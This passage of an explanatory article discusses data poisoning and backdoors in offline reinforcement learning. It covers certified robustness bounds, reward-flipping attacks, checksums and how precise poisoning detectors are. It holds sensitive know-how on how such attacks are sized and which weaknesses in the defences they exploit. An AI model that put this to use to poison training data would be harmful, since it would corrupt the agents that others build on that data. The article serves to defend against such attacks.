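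| Freeway | Noise 1 | 16.9 | 128 | 33 |
| Freeway | Noise 3 | 16.0 | 160 | 102 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | not covered | 10 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385 | none | none |
| Breakout | Noise 1 | 367 | 3 | 3 |
| Breakout | Noise 2 | 268 | 18 | 17 |
| Breakout | COPA | 326 | not covered | 7 |

The strongest protection reduced the clean return by 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout. With C51, another value-based algorithm, it reduced the return in Breakout by 74%. The return fell less in HalfCheetah, from 96.5 to 83.4 at the highest noise level.

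In their abstract, Liu, Cullen and colleagues report a performance drop of no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work, COPA. The 7% figure is for Freeway, where 70 of 976 trajectories were poisoned. In Breakout the figure is 2%, or about 75 of 3,648 trajectories. But 0.008% of 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so COPA's figure must come from a much larger dataset or contain an error, which makes the apparent 900-fold improvement unreliable.

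The guarantee covers a much smaller share of the data when an attacker edits separate transitions. Liu, Cullen and colleagues find that they can tolerate about ten times as many altered transitions as altered trajectories. For Freeway, that suggests about 700 of the 2 million transitions, or 0.035%. An attack that poisoned 1% of the transitions would alter 20,000. If the attacker spread those edits at random, every trajectory would contain about 20 of them, so the trajectory guarantee would not apply either. The trajectory guarantee is better suited to threats such as a dishonest contributor who supplied 7% of the trajectories.

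Simple attacks do less harm than the guarantee allows for. With medium noise, HalfCheetah policies earned 87.0 after clean training. Reversing the sign of the rewards in 10% of trajectories lowered this to 68.5, while the certified minimum was 48.8. With 20% reversed, the policies earned 61.0 and the certified minimum was 23.2. A cleverer attack might bring returns closer to the minimum. Liu, Cullen and colleagues do not report how a policy trained without noise would have done under the same attacks, so it is unclear how much of the resilience came from the defence.

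The bound should also limit the harm from backdoors, because it applies to any score calculated from the trained policy, including its return when a trigger is present. A backdoor planted with few enough records therefore could not ruin the average policy. Nobody has tested this on a backdoor attack, and the 10% poisoning rate used by Gong and colleagues is far higher than the transition guarantee covers.

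Liu, Cullen and colleagues calculated the bound by running their trained policies 500 times in the simulator, which a hospital could not do with patients. Purely theoretical guarantees do not require these runs. Tran proves in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* that near-optimal policies remain learnable under strong contamination in some problems where only a few of many features matter. But such a theorem does not provide a minimum return for a particular trained robot.

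### Checking where the file came from

A checksum, a short code calculated from all the bytes in a file, can catch some poisoning without a detector or a robust algorithm. With a secure method, changing even a single reward changes the code. If the developer's downloaded copy gives the same code the publisher posted, nobody has altered the file since its release. This check has practically no false alarms, and it works at any poisoning rate and any perturbation size.

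The developer has to get the checksum through a channel that the attacker does not control, since someone who can replace the file on a website can often replace the checksum beside it. A matching checksum also doesn't show that the publisher is honest, because a dishonest provider could publish a correct checksum for a poisoned file.

Checksums would be more useful if the people recording the data computed one for each trajectory immediately. A matching checksum would then rule out later edits to single transitions, the case where the certificates are weakest. Interference during recording and false trajectories submitted by contributors would still be possible, but a trajectory-level guarantee can cover a limited amount of both.

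### What an imperfect score can still do

Supporters of detection can reasonably object that keeping half the performance is a weak guarantee when the policy drives a car or chooses a treatment. The guarantee also concerns an average, so a driving policy could meet it by working well on half its trips and crashing on the rest. Weighting also needs a clean reference set, and many developers download other people's data because they have none of their own.

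Further training on clean data, a common way to remove backdoors, does not always help a poisoned agent. When Gong and colleagues tried it on four tasks, performance with the trigger present improved by only 3.4%, 8.1% and 1.2% on three of them and got slightly worse on the fourth.

A score too weak for automatic deletion can still help people choose which transitions to inspect. Suppose a file contains a million transitions, 50,000 of them poisoned, and a developer can inspect only 10,000. The table's figures depend on three assumptions: inspectors check a random sample of the flagged transitions, they recognise every false one, and each detector's precision carries over to this file.

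| How inspectors choose | Precision | Poisoned transitions found | Share of all poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 500 | 1.0% |
| GradCon, as on the robot data | 7.8% | 780 | 1.6% |
| Isolation Forest, as on Cancer (WDR attack) | 17% | 1,700 | 3.4% |
| Detector with 90% recall and 5% false positives | 49% | 4,900 | 9.8% |

Inspecting 10,000 transitions cannot clean the file, because even a perfect detector would leave 40,000 of the 50,000 false transitions in place. At a poisoning rate of 1%, GradCon's estimated precision of 1.6% would lead inspectors to 160 false transitions, 60 more than random inspection would. At five minutes per inspection, either method would take 833 hours.

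Showing that the file is poisoned at all takes far less work. At a poisoning rate of 1%, inspecting 299 random transitions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The number falls to about 186 with GradCon and to 19 with a detector whose precision is 15%. The difference could matter if each inspection requires finding a patient's paper records.

One confirmed find can also lead to others. The attack of Zhou and colleagues changes runs of about five steps, so inspectors who find one false step should check the steps around it. If the file records who supplied each trajectory, several finds from the same contributor would justify setting aside everything that contributor sent. To confirm any find, inspectors need something to compare the record with, such as the original sensor log, because nobody can tell by eye that a knee velocity is 5% too high.

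Scores can also set training weights, as the discriminator does in weighted cloning. This helps little when the score is weak. Halving the weight of everything GradCon flagged would reduce the poison's share of the total weight only from 5% to 4.8%. Cutting the weight of transitions flagged by the table's 90% recall detector to a tenth would reduce that share to about 1%. A real stumble that the detector wrongly flagged would still have some influence on the policy.
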